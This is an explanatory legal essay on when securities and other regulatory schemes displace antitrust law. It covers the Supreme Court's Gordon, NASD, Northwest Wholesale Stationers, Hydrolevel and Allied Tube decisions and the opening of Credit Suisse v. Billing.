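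Lawrence Nerheim, the SEC's general counsel, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the agency rarely needed formal orders. When the exchanges proposed a 30 percent discount for nonmembers, for example, the SEC said it had to be 40 percent, and they adopted that figure. He feared that antitrust courts would substitute their own judgments for decisions the SEC had reached in this way.

The Justices pressed Nerheim on how anyone could challenge an SEC decision not to object to a rule. Bader had tried in the Second Circuit, where the SEC defeated his petitions by arguing that it had issued no order for a court to review. Nerheim suggested that Bader should have gone to a trial court instead. Bader answered that he had done so in 1971, and that the SEC had persuaded that court to dismiss the case too.

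This exchange mattered because footnote 12 in *Silver* had described both agency jurisdiction "and ensuing judicial review." In two footnotes, the Court said that existing statutes allowed review of the SEC's actions, that another appeals court had rejected the SEC's argument to the contrary, and that the SEC no longer seemed to be making it. Future challengers could rely on that, but it did little for Gordon, whose lawyer had already failed in several courts.

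### Why price fixing could be immune when a boycott was not

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, held that this was the "different case" that *Silver* had reserved. The SEC could not have reviewed the order to cut Silver's wires, but it could change commissions directly, had received notice of every change since 1934, and had taken an active part for 15 years.

As a result, exchanges had more protection when they fixed prices than when they cut off one dealer's telephone wires. This was because the per se rule forbids competitors to agree on a price, however reasonable, while section 19(b)(9) required the SEC to decide whether the exchanges' fixed rates were reasonable. If antitrust courts could condemn all fixed rates, the SEC would have nothing left to decide. The exchanges might also be unable to obey both a court and the SEC, since the courts would consider only competition,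 while the SEC also had to consider the economic health of investors, exchanges and the industry. The New York Stock Exchange had faced no such conflict over Silver, because the SEC had no power over its decision to cut his wires.

Blackmun also rejected the Justice Department's demand for a trial. He thought immunity depended on the legal question of whether an antitrust suit would interfere with the SEC's supervision of the exchanges, and that the Department had confused this with the factual question of whether exchanges needed fixed commissions. In *Thill Securities Corp. v. New York Stock Exchange* (1970), the Seventh Circuit had sent a case back for evidence on whether the Exchange needed its rule against sharing commissions with nonmembers. Blackmun distinguished *Thill* because section 19(b) did not list such rules and no one had shown how closely the SEC reviewed them. He declined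 to follow *Thill* to the extent that it treated implied repeal as a question of fact.

An exchange can therefore be immune even if its practice is bad. The SEC had decided by 1975 that fixed commissions harmed investors and the markets, but the exchanges still won. On Blackmun's account, immunity protects the agency's authority to decide, and the exchange benefits whether the agency decides well or badly.

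However, he did not go as far as Jackson had asked. He held that immunity did not require a formal order, because the SEC's scrutiny and approval of the rates had the same effect. But he based the decision on the combination of the specific grant of power in section 19(b)(9), the SEC's long use of that power, and Congress's continued support. He did not say whether the grant alone would have been enough.

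Two concurring opinions addressed that point. Justice William O. Douglas, a former SEC chairman, reasoned that an unused power of review could not justify immunity. The SEC had to be "actively and aggressively exercising its powers," since otherwise no one would be protecting the public's interest in competition. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice William Brennan, warned that the Court had never held antitrust law inapplicable "simply because a federal agency has jurisdiction" over a defendant's activities. In his view, the SEC's general reserve power over exchange rules did not necessarily immunize them. He accepted immunity for fixed commissions because Congress had known in 1934 that exchanges fixed them, had chosen not to forbid it, and had put the practice under the SEC's direct authority.

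Everyone at the argument also accepted that the immunity had a limit. Jackson conceded that once the exchanges stopped fixing commissions, firms such as Merrill Lynch and Bache would face full antitrust liability if they agreed on rates between themselves. Nerheim went further, saying that even while the fixed minimum was in force, members who conspired to charge more than the minimum or to divide up customers could not claim immunity, and neither could an exchange that connived with them. He thought an antitrust suit over such a private deal would support the SEC's work.

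### Mutual funds and the missing resale market

The defendants in *NASD* were the association, three mutual funds, three of the funds' underwriters and nine securities firms. A mutual fund invests its shareholders' money in the securities of other companies. It must buy back its shares on demand at their portion of its net asset value, so it keeps selling new shares to avoid shrinking. The fund sells them to an underwriter, which sells them to dealers, which sell them to the public. The public pays the net asset value plus a sales charge, or "load," which in 1975 was typically as much as 8.5 percent of the total.

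An investor who paid $100 for shares might therefore get shares worth $91.50. Another investor who redeemed the same number of shares that day would receive $91.50 from the fund. A broker who matched the two at $95 could have left both better off, before charging a fee. But there was almost no resale market for fund shares. The Justice Department sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, alleging that the industry's contracts had prevented one. Some required firms to charge the full public price even when they acted only as brokers between two investors. Others forbade dealers to trade fund shares with one another.

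An active resale market had caused trouble before 1940. Most funds set each day's price from the value of their holdings at the previous day's close. For some hours, anyone who followed the market knew both the current price and the next day's. Insiders who did not have to pay the load could buy at the lower price and redeem at the higher one, at the expense of the other shareholders. The SEC calculated that this cost the shareholders of a single trust about $133,000 in one day. Dealers with no contract with the fund also ran a "bootleg market," buying shares from departing investors or other dealers and reselling them below the official price.

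Congress responded with the Investment Company Act of 1940. The parties disputed how much Congress cared about the bootleg market. Gerald Norton, who argued for the Justice Department, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the SEC's 3,500-page study contained a single paragraph on the subject. He said the abuses that Congress listed in the Act were those of the funds themselves.

### Immunity under section 22(f)

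Section 22(d) of the Investment Company Act required dealers to sell fund shares to the public at the official offering price. Everyone agreed that obeying this requirement could not violate the Sherman Act. The defendants wanted the Court to read "dealer" to include a firm acting as a broker, which would have made most of their restrictions compulsory.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, refused to extend section 22(d) to brokers. Congress had defined "broker" and "dealer" separately, and the SEC had said since 1941 that the section did not cover brokers. Powell added that courts may imply immunity only on "a convincing showing of clear repugnancy" between antitrust law and the regulatory system, and he found no such showing here.

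The defendants did better with section 22(f), which prohibited a mutual fund from restricting the transfer of its shares unless it disclosed the restriction in its registration statement and complied with any rules the SEC made. The Justice Department argued that this covered only limits printed on the share certificates, not contracts among funds, underwriters and dealers. Powell read it more broadly, because the bootleg market had grown out of the distribution system and Congress had wanted funds to be able to deal with it there. Seven of the government's eight counts attacked vertical agreements, meaning agreements between firms at different levels of the distribution chain, and he concluded that section 22(f) authorized these restrictions.

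The SEC had never issued a rule under section 22(f). Walter North, arguing for the agency, said it had exercised "tacit surveillance" over the industry's contracts, which were all on file with the SEC. When a Justice asked whether the contracts would qualify even if the SEC did not look at them, North said he did not think it made any difference.

Powell accepted most of this. He reasoned that section 22(f) let a fund impose a disclosed restriction unless the SEC objected, so the SEC's decision not to object was the kind of oversight Congress had planned. He described the SEC's three decades of acceptance as "an informed administrative judgment" rather than a failure to regulate. Such restrictions would be per se illegal under the Sherman Act, but the SEC had the power to permit them, so he saw no way to reconcile the Act with the SEC's authority.

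The basis for immunity in *NASD* is weaker than the one in *Gordon*. The SEC had spent 15 years studying commissions and forcing changes in them, but it had made no comparable study of whether the mutual-fund restrictions harmed competition. It had recently begun to consider the problem, and in November 1974 it asked the NASD to change its rules so that brokers could match buyers and sellers at negotiated prices. Powell's argument depends almost entirely on the wording of section 22(f), and would not help a defendant whose regulatory statute required the agency to approve a restriction before it took effect.

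### Immunity from pervasive supervision

The government's remaining count accused the NASD and its members of a horizontal conspiracy to stop a resale market from developing. Powell found that neither section 22(d) nor section 22(f) authorized this conduct, so the defendants needed another basis for immunity. The SEC, which had supported them on the other seven counts, took no position on this one.

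The majority found that basis in the SEC's supervision as a whole. Under the Maloney Act, the NASD had to submit proposed rule changes to the SEC for approval. The SEC could also request changes to existing rules and impose them if the NASD refused. The Investment Company Act gave the SEC broad authority over mutual funds as well. Powell held that this supervision was "sufficiently pervasive" to displace the Sherman Act for the challenged conduct.

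The Justice Department had tried to avoid this result by arguing that it was challenging the NASD's unofficial interpretations of its rules, and members' conduct that went beyond the rules, rather than the rules themselves. Powell saw "no meaningful distinction" between a rule and the way the NASD construed and implemented it, because the SEC could oversee both. This reasoning helps any supervised SRO, since it must constantly interpret its own rules and cannot ask its agency to approve every interpretation in advance.

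Powell emphasized that the members' own efforts to encourage the restrictions were closely related to the agreements that section 22(f) allowed. It would make little sense to let a fund restrict resale but punish dealers for urging it to do so. He referred to implying immunity in "particular and discrete instances" and did not hold that everything the NASD or its members might do was exempt. The decision is therefore consistent with the concessions in *Gordon* about private deals among brokers, since those deals had no such connection to anything the SEC had allowed.

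*NASD* nevertheless looked like the more important precedent at the time. Gonzo (1975), in *SEC Regulation as a Pervasive Regulatory Scheme*, observed that if courts read *Gordon* as resting on the specific words of section 19(b)(9), it might have little value outside fixed commissions, which were probably "a thing of the past." The reasoning in *NASD* about pervasive supervision could apply to much more of what an SRO does. The Court drew on both decisions in 2007, when it set out a four-part test for implied immunity in securities cases.

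### Justice White's dissent

Justice Byron White, joined by Justices Douglas, Brennan and Marshall, accused the majority of reversing the presumption against implied immunity. In his view, the decision made immunity "the rule" whenever an agency had authority to approve business conduct, even if Congress had not told it to consider competition.

White relied on earlier cases in which defendants had faced antitrust suits despite an agency's formal approval. In *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* (1959), the Federal Communications Commission had approved an exchange of television stations. In *California v. Federal Power Commission* (1962), the Federal Power Commission had approved a merger and had taken competition into account. White could not see why the SEC's failure to disapprove should protect the mutual funds when formal approval had not been enough in those cases. Section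 22(f) did not mention antitrust law or direct the SEC to consider competition. It was worded as a prohibition with exceptions, and he objected that the Court had never before "labored to find hidden immunities" in a statute.

White proposed a stricter test, under which a court should imply immunity only if Congress had clearly replaced antitrust law with "a differing competitive regime," defined by specific standards of competition and enforced by an agency. He thought *Gordon* met this test because Congress, having told the SEC to ensure "reasonable" commissions, could not have expected antitrust courts to go on treating every fixed price as unreasonable. In his view, the mutual-fund restrictions did not meet it because Congress had given the SEC no standard for judging their effect on competition.

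White also saw an inconsistency in the majority's account: Powell had held that the regulatory system could not work unless the restrictions were immune, yet the SEC had already asked the NASD to prohibit some of them. Powell wrote that the case for immunity on the conspiracy count was just as strong now that the SEC had decided to introduce some competition. He warned that an antitrust suit could subject the defendants to "duplicative and inconsistent standards." His reply is fair if the system needs the SEC's discretion rather than the restrictions themselves. White's more basic objection was that nothing indicated the SEC had considered how these restrictions affected competition. Powell noted, more generally, that the SEC had repeatedly said it weighed competition in supervising the NASD.

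Stewart's position is also hard to explain. He warned in *Gordon* that jurisdiction alone confers no immunity, yet on the same day he joined the five-justice majority in *NASD*. He did not write separately in *NASD*, but he may have thought that section 22(f), like section 19(b)(9), showed that Congress had considered the particular practice. That would explain his vote on seven of the counts, but not on the eighth, where the majority conceded that no section authorized the conduct.

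### Where regulation was not enough

Israel, Singer and colleagues (1975), in *Securities Regulations and Antitrust Laws*, grouped the cases in which the Court had refused immunity by why it refused. In some, the agency had no authority over the conduct. In others, the agency had authority, but its control over the industry was not pervasive or Congress had signaled that antitrust law should still apply. In a few, the agency had the power to grant immunity and had not used it.

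*NASD* comes closest to the last of these groups, which includes *Borden*, the farm-marketing case Judge Waterman cited in his *Silver* dissent. But the two statutes treated agency silence differently. The milk agreements in *Borden* could gain protection only if the Secretary of Agriculture took part in and approved them, which he had not done, while in *NASD* a mutual fund's disclosed restriction was valid until the SEC objected.

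*United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), decided four weeks after *Silver*, shows that an agency's express approval may not confer antitrust immunity. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, approved a merger of two large Philadelphia banks. The Bank Merger Act of 1960 required the Comptroller to consider the effect on competition, though, as Israel and colleagues noted, it did not say how much weight to give it. The Justice Department sued and won. In *Gordon*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for the different result. Congress had not intended the Bank Merger Act to displace antitrust law, the standards of the two laws did not conflict, and the Comptroller did not keep supervising the matter after approving it. The SEC, by contrast, could keep revising commission rates.

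In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), an electric utility refused to connect its lines with those of towns that wanted to run their own power systems. The utility argued that it was protected from antitrust law because the Federal Power Commission could order such connections if the public interest required them. The Court disagreed because the Commission's authority was limited and Congress had left such relationships mainly to voluntary agreement. The refusal was the company's own commercial decision. The Court said that courts should hesitate to find immunity when "business judgment and not regulatory coercion" governs a relationship in the first instance.

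The Court could have decided *NASD* the other way on that principle, as White pointed out, because the funds and dealers had also chosen their restrictions themselves. The best distinction is that the Federal Power Commission had power to overcome a refusal to connect, while section 22(f) contemplated that funds would restrict the transfer of their shares. An antitrust order requiring Otter Tail to connect would have required something the Commission could also require, whereas an order forbidding the mutual-fund restrictions would have prohibited what the SEC was allowing.

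The Court considered implied antitrust immunity again in *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross of Kansas City* (1981). In 1974 Congress had created a system of local health planning agencies to discourage unnecessary construction and hold down costs. Blue Cross, a health insurer, refused to accept a new hospital as a participating provider because the local planning agency had not approved it. The hospital sued under the antitrust laws. Blue Cross replied that it was carrying out national health planning policy, and the lower courts held that it was immune.

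The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, in another opinion by Powell. The planning agency could study needs and make recommendations, but it had no regulatory authority over Blue Cross, and no regulator had required or approved the refusal. Blue Cross had acted on its own initiative, in line with a policy it believed Congress favored. Powell left open the possibility of immunity in other circumstances, such as when a planning agency had expressly urged health-care providers to cooperate in a particular way to save money. *National Gerimedical* makes it hard for a private body to claim immunity when it enforces a public goal without a regulator's authority, even if its aims closely match those of Congress.

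### Ricci: an antitrust suit that waits for the agency

A court can sometimes keep an antitrust case but pause it while an agency resolves questions within its expertise, rather than grant immunity or go straight to trial. Lawyers call this primary jurisdiction. In *Ricci v. Chicago Mercantile Exchange* (1973), a trader alleged that the exchange had arbitrarily taken a membership from him and transferred it, violating its own rules and the Commodity Exchange Act. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, told the trial court to put the antitrust suit on hold until the Commodity Exchange Commission, a federal agency, had decided whether the transfer was proper.

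If the agency found that the exchange had broken a valid rule, the exchange could hardly claim that the regulatory statute protected it, and the antitrust suit would go forward. If the agency found that the exchange had followed its rules and the statute, the court would still have to decide a substantial question about immunity. White, who wrote the majority opinion in *Ricci*, emphasized in his *NASD* dissent that an agency finding that the exchange had obeyed its rules would not by itself create immunity.

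The Justice Department cited *Ricci* in *Gordon* to argue for a closer, case-by-case inquiry. Nerheim replied that *Ricci* involved disputed facts, such as whether the trader had given up his membership voluntarily and whether he owed money to another party. Blackmun agreed that the cases differed. No one disputed that the exchanges had fixed commissions or that section 19(b)(9) covered the practice, so a referral to the SEC would have served no purpose. Waiting for an agency makes most sense in a disciplinary case like Ricci's, where the outcome depends on whether an SRO correctly applied a rule to one person. But a trader who has lost a membership may then have to go through two proceedings before recovering damages.

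### Who reviewed what

An agency's power to review the conduct helped the defendants in some of these cases, but even its approval did not guarantee immunity.

| Case | Who reviewed what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Silver* (1963) | The SEC could change the Exchange's rules but could not review the order to cut Silver's wires | No immunity |
| *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) | The Comptroller approved the merger but did not supervise it afterward | No immunity |
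| *Otter Tail* (1973) | The Federal Power Commission could order a connection but had not required the refusal to connect | No immunity |
| *Ricci* (1973) | The Commodity Exchange Commission could decide whether the transfer broke the exchange's rules or the statute | Suit on hold until the agency decided |
| *Gordon* (1975) | The SEC studied and changed commissions, and finally abolished fixed rates | Immunity |
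| *NASD* (1975), vertical restrictions | The SEC had the contracts on file and could forbid the restrictions, but made no rule against them | Immunity under section 22(f) |
| *NASD* (1975), horizontal conspiracy | The SEC approved the association's rules and could change them | Immunity from pervasive supervision |
| *National Gerimedical* (1981) | A local agency planned health services but had no power over Blue Cross | No immunity |

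## Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985): private bodies with no regulatory mandate

The New York Stock Exchange owed Silver a hearing because it relied on the 1934 Act to excuse its boycott. Most trade associations, buying groups and standards bodies have no such statute, but some lower courts applied *Silver*'s hearing requirement to them. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985), a dispute about rebates on office supplies.

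### An expulsion without reasons

Northwest was a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest bought their inventory. Nonmembers could buy at the same price, but each year Northwest divided its profits among the members as a rebate on their purchases. The rebates had recently been 11 to 14 percent of what members paid, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pacific Stationery & Printing Co. v. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc.* (1983). Northwest also ran warehouses, so its members could fill large or unusual orders faster than a shop could on its own.

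Pacific Stationery, a member since 1958, sold at wholesale as well as retail. In 1974 Northwest amended its bylaws to forbid members from doing both, but let Pacific stay. In 1977 a controlling share of Pacific's stock changed hands, and the new owners did not officially tell Northwest's directors, which apparently broke another bylaw. The members voted to expel Pacific in 1978, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Northwest later said the reason was the unreported change of ownership, while Pacific said it was the wholesale business. The minutes of the directors' meeting did not settle the question.

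Pacific sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act. It offered little evidence that the expulsion had harmed competition or even done Pacific much harm. Its rebates in its last year of membership were about $10,000, while its sales in fiscal 1978 were about $7.6 million. It mainly argued that an expulsion without any procedural protection was a group boycott and illegal per se. The trial judge disagreed and applied the rule of reason. He saw no restraint of competition, "as distinguished from possible damage to the Plaintiff," and ruled for Northwest without a trial.

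### How the Ninth Circuit used Silver

The Ninth Circuit reversed 2–1. Judge Ferguson, writing for the majority, held that the expulsion was a boycott, normally illegal per se, because losing the rebates and the warehouse service must have impaired Pacific's ability to compete with the other members. He then considered whether Northwest qualified for an exception that a California trial court had drawn from *Silver* in *Denver Rockets v. All-Pro Management* (1971).

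Under *Denver Rockets*, a court would judge a boycott by the rule of reason if the association met three conditions. It needed a legislative mandate for self-regulation "or otherwise." Its action had to serve the policy behind self-regulation and go no further than necessary. It also needed procedures that prevented arbitrary decisions and gave courts a basis for review. The words "or otherwise" came from Goldberg's opinion in *Silver*, which mentioned a justification "derived from the policy of another statute or otherwise." They allowed courts to apply *Silver* where there was no regulatory statute, as in *Denver Rockets*, which concerned a professional sports league that claimed no exemption from Congress.

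Ferguson found statutory support for Northwest's self-regulation in section 4 of the Robinson-Patman Act, the federal law against price discrimination. Section 4 allows a cooperative to return its earnings to members in proportion to their purchases, and he inferred from this that Congress considered self-regulation appropriate for cooperatives. But because Northwest had not given Pacific a hearing, he concluded that it could not use the exception and that the expulsion was illegal per se.

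Judge Norris, dissenting, called the ruling unprecedented. In his view, the safeguards in *Silver* served purposes peculiar to the 1934 Act and unrelated to a law about rebates. State law ordinarily governs a cooperative's relationship with its members, and the Oregon statute under which Northwest was organized left termination of membership to the bylaws. Norris thought the majority was in effect writing a federal hearing requirement into every state's law on cooperatives. He also saw no need for a hearing to create a record, since a plaintiff can obtain documents and testimony through discovery. That argument is only partly convincing, because discovery produces whatever records a body kept, and Northwest's minutes did not show why it had acted.

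### Why the missing hearing did not matter

The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit without dissent, and Justices Marshall and Powell took no part. Justice William Brennan, who had joined Stewart's concurrence in *Gordon*, wrote the opinion. He read *Silver*'s hearing requirement as a limit on the 1934 Act's exception to the Sherman Act.

Northwest had no exemption from the antitrust laws that a hearing requirement could limit. Section 4 of the Robinson-Patman Act protected its rebates from a charge of price discrimination, and the congressional report on the bill made clear that the section did nothing more. The section did not provide a mandate for self-regulation or displace any part of the Sherman Act.

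More generally, Brennan wrote, if the expulsion was illegal per se, "no amount of procedural protection would save it." If it did not violate section 1, the lack of a hearing could not make it illegal per se, because antitrust law does not itself require a joint venture to follow any particular procedure. This agrees with the main text of Goldberg's opinion in *Silver* but is hard to reconcile with the looser wording of its footnotes. Brennan did not discuss the phrase "or otherwise," but on his reasoning it cannot extend the hearing requirement to a body that has no regulatory mandate.

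*Silver*'s requirement therefore still applies to an organization that relies on a regulatory statute to excuse a boycott. It does not apply to a buying cooperative, a trade association or a voluntary safety group such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up. The swindler in Stewart's dissent could not collect treble damages from one of these bodies merely because it had refused to hear him. But an honest firm expelled without explanation also has no antitrust claim unless it can show that the expulsion harmed competition. It may have a claim under state law, since the decisions Goldberg cited in *Silver* had made private associations pay damages for unfair expulsions. State laws differ, however, and Oregon's statute on cooperatives did not require a hearing.

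### Market power or control of something rivals need

Brennan still had to decide whether the expulsion was the kind of boycott that is illegal per se, so he looked for what the earlier cases had in common. In most of them, competitors had tried to disadvantage a rival by denying it relationships it needed, or by pressing suppliers or customers to do so. The boycott often cut off a supply, a facility or a market the rival needed to compete. The boycotters frequently dominated their market, as in *Silver*, *Associated Press* and *Fashion Originators' Guild*. They generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient or competitive. Brennan added that a boycott need not have every one of these traits to be illegal per se.

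A wholesale purchasing cooperative did not fit this description. By buying and storing goods together, small retailers could lower their prices and compete better with large ones. Such a group needs rules, and requiring members to report a change of ownership might help it track whether they can pay their bills. The Supreme Court therefore held that a firm expelled from a buying cooperative cannot invoke the per se rule unless it shows that the cooperative has market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition." Otherwise the rule of reason applies. Pacific had alleged neither market power nor exclusive access, relying instead on the lack of a hearing. The Court sent the case back for the Ninth Circuit to review the trial judge's rule-of-reason finding.

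In two footnotes, Brennan left open ways for an excluded firm to challenge its exclusion. Pacific could still buy from Northwest, but on worse terms, and he wrote that such unequal treatment might also be illegal per se if it put a competitor at a severe disadvantage. Pacific also argued that the ownership rule was a pretext, because the members had known of the sale all along. Brennan replied that a court might infer an anticompetitive motive if an expulsion had no substantial connection to the purposes that justify a cooperative, but that it should do so under the rule of reason, which also requires the plaintiff to prove harm to competition.

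The opinion is less clear about a body with market power. Brennan said that a court should not presume harm without market power. He did not say that every expulsion by a powerful body is illegal per se, and his list of traits suggests that a good efficiency argument could still exempt a case from the per se rule. A cooperative's savings on warehousing are an obvious efficiency. It is harder to say whether a body that excludes a product as dangerous is making the market more competitive or only safer.

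### A seal of approval and a supply of gas

In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the maker of a ceramic gas burner for heating houses sued the American Gas Association and ten of its members: two gas utilities, two pipeline companies and six manufacturers of gas burners. The association tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. The plaintiff had submitted its burner twice without getting the seal. It alleged that the burner was safer and more efficient than approved models and just as durable, that the tests were not objective, and that its competitors influenced them. It also alleged that the utilities would not supply gas for unapproved burners.

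The trial court dismissed the complaint, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed because the plaintiff had not alleged any injury to the public, such as an appreciable fall in sales of gas burners. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion that relied on the refusal to supply gas. Nobody will buy a burner they cannot get gas for, "whatever may be [its] virtues," so an agreement to withhold gas was by its nature a restraint that the Sherman Act forbids, even if the victim was one manufacturer too small to matter to the economy. The Court ruled only that the complaint stated a claim, and did not find that the tests were biased or that the utilities had actually refused anyone gas.

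The Court in *Radiant Burners* also did not hold that denying the seal was illegal in itself. Customers can ignore a missing seal, but they cannot do without gas. Brennan's 1985 summary of the case as one about "denial of necessary certification" is broader, but the word "necessary" keeps much of that distinction. In a 1995 speech, *Antitrust Implications in Standard Setting*, FTC member Varney described a ruling in favor of an institute whose certification was valuable only for prestige. No government had adopted its standards, and customers did not insist on its certificate. A certifier faces more antitrust risk when a firm cannot sell without its approval.

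### The boiler code and the missing safeguards

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). Many firms could not easily sell their products without its approval. ASME was a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members and over 400 codes and standards. The codes were only advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one on boilers. It required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel's version included a short time delay, which kept bubbling water from shutting off the boiler needlessly. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a McDonnell & Miller customer, decided to switch to Hydrolevel's device.

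John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff routinely sent the letter to Hardin, who answered the question he had helped write. He treated the answer as "unofficial," so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. ASME sent it out on its stationery, signed by an employee who had not checked it.

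The answer stated that with a time delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This did not follow, since a device mounted high enough would still stop the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME's boiler committee replied in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. A later ASME investigation missed James's part in the original letter and cleared everyone. His role became public in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold everything but the lawsuit for salvage value.

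A jury found ASME liable, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding six to three. Justice Blackmun's majority opinion held that ASME was liable for people acting with its apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe they spoke for it. ASME was liable even though it had never approved the scheme and Hardin and James had not meant to benefit it. Blackmun reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. If it were liable only for what it had approved, it would have a reason to know as little as possible about its committees.

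Justice Powell's dissent, which Justices White and Rehnquist joined, called this strict liability for a public service. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and Powell thought that it had no adequate way to protect itself and might stop answering them. Blackmun replied that ASME had already begun to protect itself by publishing its interpretations, and that the review had led it to correct a few of them. This is a good answer on prevention, but it does not address Powell's complaint that the liability was disproportionate. The trial court had entered judgment against ASME for more than $7 million, which the Second Circuit found excessive, while McDonnell & Miller and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, had settled for $800,000 between them. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

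The decision settled who is liable for a standards body's corrupted ruling. Citing *Silver*, Blackmun noted that nobody in the case was challenging an interpretation of the code that ASME had adopted in good faith and on reasonable safety grounds. He did not say what test such an interpretation would have to pass.

### What fair procedure still does for a voluntary body

The Court said more about procedure in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, a private group with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt with little change. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic as well as steel tubing for electrical wires. The concern that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire had some scientific basis. The country's largest maker of steel tubing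 and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting. They paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses, and group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group, though it had circumvented the rules, had not broken them.

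A jury applying the rule of reason found the steel company liable and set damages at $3.8 million before trebling, though it also found that the company had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. The company argued that the immunity for lobbying protected it because so many governments copied the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because no government had given the association any official authority, and some of the people who voted on its standards had economic reasons to restrain trade. The company had obeyed the association's rules, but the Court held that this was not enough because those rules had not stopped interested members from biasing the result.

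Brennan, who wrote this opinion too, said that private safety standards can have significant benefits for competition if they rest on "objective expert judgments" and if procedures keep members with a financial interest from biasing them. He said that this potential had led most lower courts to judge product standards under the rule of reason. Procedure is thus part of a standards body's defense on the merits. A body can better justify excluding a product if it can show that independent experts applied a published test, and a written decision with reasons makes it harder to call that justification a pretext. Checks on who may speak for the body also reduce the risk of another *Hydrolevel*.

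The Exchange denied Silver notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. Hydrolevel, by contrast, was able to complain and received a reply, and the maker of plastic tubing got a vote and an appeal. Both still lost before the standard-setting bodies because people with a stake in a competing product had helped to make the decision. A voluntary certifier therefore gains more from keeping competitors out of individual decisions than from adding more hearings. Even then, its members take a separate risk if they agree not to deal with anyone who fails the test. A court may condemn that agreement, however fair the test was, if the members control something the excluded firm needs, as the gas utilities allegedly did in *Radiant Burners*.

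## Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007): the four-part test for implied immunity

*Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007) was the Supreme Court's first case on the conflict between antitrust and securities law since *Gordon* and *NASD* 32 years earlier. The defendants were investment banks, not an exchange or a dealers' association, and the SEC had already prohibited most of what the plaintiffs accused them of doing, but the Court still granted them immunity. It set out four considerations for deciding when securities law displaces antitrust law and applied them more generously to defendants than *Silver* would suggest.

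### How banks sell a new stock

A company makes an initial public offering (IPO) when it first sells its shares to the public. It usually hires a group of investment banks, called a syndicate or the underwriters, to handle the sale. The banks promise to buy all the new shares on a set date and resell them to investors at an agreed price. Their commission is the discount the company gives them on that price. The company knows how much money it will receive, and the banks bear the risk that too few people want the shares. Working as a group spreads that risk and helps the banks reach more investors.

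The banks must choose a price before anyone has traded the shares. They file a preliminary estimate with the SEC and then hold a "road show," at which they and the company's representatives meet potential investors. They ask how many shares each investor might buy, at what price, and how long the investor would keep them. The industry calls this "book building." The banks and the company use the answers to set the price and the number of shares.

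Competing banks therefore have to agree on a price, which in most industries would be illegal per se. The Supreme Court understood the investors' complaints to challenge the ways in which the banks had used syndicates to collect more than the agreed commissions, not the syndicates or the agreed commissions themselves.

### Laddering, tying and excessive commissions

In January 2002, sixty investors filed two class actions against ten leading banks, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Credit Suisse First Boston. They alleged that between March 1997 and December 2000 the banks had handled the IPOs of several hundred technology companies and had agreed to impose three conditions on investors who wanted shares. Investors apparently accepted the conditions because the shares were in such demand.

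The first condition was "laddering," a promise to buy more of the same stock after the IPO at rising prices. If the IPO price was $20, an investor who wanted 1,000 shares might have to promise to buy another 1,000 at $30 and 1,000 more at $40. These orders would help push up the market price that later buyers paid. The second was "tying," a requirement to buy other, less attractive securities from the banks. The third was an excessive commission. An investor might pay the bank unusually high commissions on other trades, or buy shares in a company's later offering, on which the bank would earn another fee.

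A bank that did these things alone could violate securities law, but section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The investors alleged that the banks had agreed to impose the conditions and had shared data on their customers' trades to check that the customers kept their promises. One of the two complaints also included a Robinson-Patman Act claim alleging bribery between the banks and large investors.

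Other investors had made similar accusations in a class action under the securities laws, and the SEC had also filed complaints. The antitrust suits added the prospect of treble damages.

### Dismissal and reinstatement

Judge William Pauley, the federal trial judge in New York, dismissed the antitrust suits in November 2003. He dismissed them "with prejudice," so the investors could not bring them again, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Citigroup, Others Win IPO Ruling*. Pauley recognized that SEC rules prohibited the alleged laddering and tying, but he found immunity because the SEC had broad authority over how banks allocate shares and earn commissions. He wrote that without immunity, antitrust law would conflict with a scheme that "empowers the [SEC] to allow conduct that the antitrust law would prohibit" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Finds That Securities Laws Preempt*,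 2007). He also dismissed the investors' state antitrust claims.

In *Billing v. Credit Suisse First Boston Ltd* (2005), the Second Circuit reinstated the suits. Judge Richard Wesley wrote that Pauley's decision "goes too far" because the heart of the alleged conduct "finds no shelter in the securities laws." He recognized two grounds for implied immunity and held that neither applied to the banks.

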